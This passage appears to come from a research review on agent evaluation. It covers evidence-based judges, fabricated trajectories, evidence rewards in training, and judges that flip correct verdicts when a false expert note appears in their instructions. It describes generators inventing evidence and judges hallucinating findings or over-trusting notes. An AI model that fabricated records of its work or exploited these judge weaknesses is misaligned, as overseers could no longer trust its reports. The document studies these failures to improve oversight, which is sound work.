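- who may read which records
- which events can cause which others, and what links them, such as a shared ticket number
- the form of the answer, so that the program can read it without interpreting prose
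- a record of every tool call

A tool drafts these rules by observing the agent, and a person then corrects the draft. A draft based on one run covers only the systems the agent used in that run. If the agent never searched the returns database, the draft won't require it to, and the reviewer has to notice the omission. The program also can't detect evidence that reached the agent some other way, such as in its prompt.

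The rules can be wrong or debatable even though the program applies them consistently. Another question asked whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The agent answered yes, partly because Patty had attended a meeting with both of them. The program marked this wrong because her role had no access to meeting transcripts. But people also learn things by attending meetings, so the rule measures access to records more than what Patty could have known.

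Flynt multiplies each score by $(1-v)^2$, where $v$ is the share of tool calls that broke an access or date rule, and the agent in that case broke the access rule seven times. With a weight of 60% on the search, its score before the penalty was $0.6(0.384) = 0.230$. The published score, which should include the penalty, is also 0.230, so the program seems not to have applied it.

On the 39 questions about absence, the agent's average answer score was 0.359 with search tools and 0.487 without them, when it could only guess. A shallow search that finds nothing might well lead an agent to say that nothing exists. Flynt reports no human check of the rules or the scores, so errors in the answer key are harder to rule out.

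GroundEval is an evaluator meant for comparing versions of an agent. Its list of places the agent didn't search would also give a revision loop precise feedback, much like the list of unread files in the study of overclaiming, but Flynt didn't test this.

### Whether fluent writing can pass

Some kinds of evidence are hard for a program to check. If an agent is asked how many times a person in a video picks up a cup, a model usually has to judge whether the agent's observations support its count. That model might mistake good writing for evidence.

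*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The benchmark has 100 questions about 71 videos, and each question comes with three to seven "milestones", the pieces of evidence that an answer requires. A judge, Claude Opus 4.7, reads the milestones and the agent's trajectory, without the answer key, and scores the trajectory from 0 to 1.

For 50 questions, the researchers wrote a false trajectory that confidently stated the correct answer and gave plausible general reasoning, but contained no tool calls or observations. The false trajectories scored 0.096 on average, compared with 0.758 for genuine trajectories on the same questions. Every genuine trajectory scored higher than every false one.

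That test is fairly easy because the false trajectories contained no evidence. In a harder test, the researchers took genuine trajectories and removed everything that supported a single milestone, including the tool call, its result and every later mention, but left the rest unchanged. The average score fell by 0.41, and in 73% of cases the judge lowered its label for exactly that milestone. In the other 27%, its report would not have pointed a generator to the missing evidence.

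An and colleagues concede that the judge can't reliably distinguish a genuine trajectory from one written afterwards by someone who already knows the answer and includes every required observation. They consider this case outside their test because their agents see neither the answers nor the milestones, and every observation comes from an actual tool call.

This limit could matter much more in a revision loop. A useful report shows the generator which evidence is missing, such as the model number on the laptop, which it never read. If the generator writes its own account of what it saw, it can claim to have read the number without watching the video again, just as GPT-4 added a friend called Lisa to the college essay. The tools therefore have to write the record, and the generator must not be able to edit it.

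The judge's overall scores agreed reasonably well with those of two of the researchers, who rated 100 trajectories without knowing which system had produced them (correlation 0.77). Agreement on whether the agent had collected the required evidence was 0.71. The judge also scored right answers higher than wrong ones, on average 0.922 versus 0.456. However, some milestones contain the value the agent has to find, such as a model code, so the judge could often work out the right answer without the key. All of these tests used the judge as an evaluator.

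### Rewarding an agent for the evidence it finds

The nearest thing to a test under pressure comes from training. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, trained agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Each training question came with a list of facts that an agent would need to find. After each run, a judge (Qwen-Flash) read the tools' results, which a program had divided into numbered passages, and identified the first passage that explicitly stated each fact. If a question has $K$ facts and a search uncovers $n$ new ones, that search earns

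$$r = \frac{n}{K}.$$

An agent earns the reward for each fact only once, and its own inferences don't count. The passages come from the tools, so the agent can't earn the reward by writing its own evidence. It also earns a separate reward for a correct final answer.

Adding the evidence reward to the answer reward raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 5.0 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 3.6 points for one with 30 billion. The same judge model decided whether the final answers were right, but it did so by comparing them with an answer key, which is an easier task than judging evidence. The agents' answers therefore improved as they raised the judge's evidence score, as they should if the score is trustworthy.

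Performance depended on the balance between the two rewards. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the smaller model scored 34.7% with no evidence reward, 45.9% when that reward had a weight of 0.5, and 37.2% at a weight of 1. Luo and colleagues suggest that too much emphasis on collecting evidence can make an agent worse at putting it together. A revision loop that scored only evidence could plausibly have a similar problem, although it would change one answer rather than the model itself.

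People checked the judge on 67 facts from ten of the runs. The judge was right about whether the passages supported a fact in 61 of the 67 cases (91.0%), and its accuracy at naming the first supporting passage was 94.0%. With only 67 facts, the 91.0% result is consistent with a true accuracy of about 82% to 96%, and the uncertainty is probably greater because the facts come from only ten runs.

Raw accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. In a larger sample of training runs, the judge found support for a median of 42% of the facts when the final answer was right and 26% when it was wrong. If the ten runs were similar, a judge that marked every fact as unsupported would have been right more than half the time. Luo and colleagues don't separate the judge's errors into missed evidence and false credit. The difference matters in a loop because missed evidence sends the agent back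 for an unnecessary search, while false credit lets an unsupported answer through.

### Judges that investigate

The judges so far depend on what the agent's run happened to record. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, cover judges that look for the missing evidence themselves. An ordinary judge maps the work $x$ and some fixed context $C$, such as a rubric, to a verdict:

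$$\hat{y} = J(x, C).$$

An agentic judge starts with the same material but collects more before it decides. At each step it takes an action, such as running a test or opening a file, and gets back an observation. After $T$ steps, its verdict can depend on the observations $o_1$ to $o_T$ as well as on $x$ and $C$:

$$\hat{y} = g(x, C, o_1, \dots, o_T).$$

For the €60 credit, the judge might query the customer's balance, find no new credit, check whether the payment is still pending, and only then fail the run. Asking the same question several times and taking a vote doesn't make a judge agentic under this definition, because the extra calls check nothing new.

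The case for this design is strong in principle, since a judge can't learn the state of a database from a log that doesn't show it. But You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found that the extra machinery didn't bring consistent improvements. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge's preferences between answers match people's, and querying a database does little to help predict which of two replies people will prefer. You et al. therefore call for benchmarks that test how reliably a judge seeks evidence. Until those exist, a developer can't assume that a judge with tools is worth its extra cost on a given task.

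Some older evidence from inside a revision loop supports this design. In *CRITIC*, real search results helped much more than evidence the model had made up. But that test used short factual questions, which are very different from the work of an agent that inspects files and databases.

### When a false note overrides the evidence

A judge can collect the right evidence and still return the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested four judges that could read an agent's whole trajectory, run code, query databases and inspect files: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks came from five datasets covering databases, file systems, web research, command-line work and software bugs. Each dataset has a program or other fixed check that determines whether the agent succeeded.

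Each judge assessed every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the run three more times with a note in its instructions that contradicted this verdict, whether or not the verdict was right. The note said that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently determined that the agent had met all the requirements, or that it had left some unmet. Up to 40% of the verdicts that were right without the note became wrong with it, depending on the judge and dataset.

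In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge queried the database, found all 200 rows, and gave the run 0.99. With the note, the judge made the same query and found the same rows, but failed the run with a score of 0.70.

Some verdicts would have changed in a second assessment even without a note. Taking the majority of three reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so the note probably caused slightly fewer changes than the raw figures suggest. The noise matters more for a weaker note, in which a reviewer admitted to having only skimmed the run, because only about one in ten correct verdicts changed with it.

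The researchers had another model compare each changed verdict with the judge's original assessment and classify what had gone wrong. It found three patterns:

- *Over-trust.* The judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion in its own words, and then sides with the note. This accounted for 67% of the harmful changes with Sonnet and 75% with Opus.
- *Hallucination.* The judge makes up evidence that supports the note.
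- *Under-investigation.* The judge stops at the first sign that the note is right.

The two open models, Qwen and GPT-OSS, showed a more even mix of the three. Each pattern affects a different part of the process that You and colleagues describe. Under-investigation ends the sequence of actions too early, hallucination adds a finding that no action returned, and over-trust causes an error in the last step, $g$, when the judge already has all the evidence.

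More investigation alone is unlikely to stop judges from trusting too readily. The two Claude judges' verdicts were slightly more likely to change in assessments that took more steps (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the two open models' verdicts were slightly less likely to change. These correlations don't show that investigating makes a judge easier to mislead, because difficult cases may take longer and leave more room for doubt.

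The wording of the note mattered a great deal. On three of the datasets, the researchers counted how many extra kinds of error Sonnet reported when a note was present. A note stating that an error existed had a far larger effect than one asking the judge to check for it. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and a note attributed to an expert had more effect than one attributed to an earlier model judge, although the earlier judge's opinion still had a substantial effect. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

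On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, possibly because its logs contain passing tests that make a false note of success easier to believe. In a loop, a false note of failure could lead the generator to change work that was already right.

Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful changes but never eliminated them. They also made the judges ignore some correct notes, which lost helpful corrections. A general instruction to distrust notes can't easily avoid this tradeoff, because the judge can't identify the false ones in advance. The results on wording suggest a simpler precaution, which is to present a reviewer's suspicion as something to check. For example, "Check whether all 200 rows are present" directs the judge to the possible problem without telling it what to conclude.

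Nobody has repeated this experiment inside a revision loop, where such notes would be common. From the second round on, the judge may see its own previous verdict, another judge's report, or the generator's statement that it has fixed everything. A developer can leave these out and give each round's judge only the current work and the evidence. Computing the verdict from separate labels with a script, as Qin and colleagues do, would stop the judge from overriding its findings at the last step. This would protect only partly, because the notes also changed which individual errors Sonnet reported.
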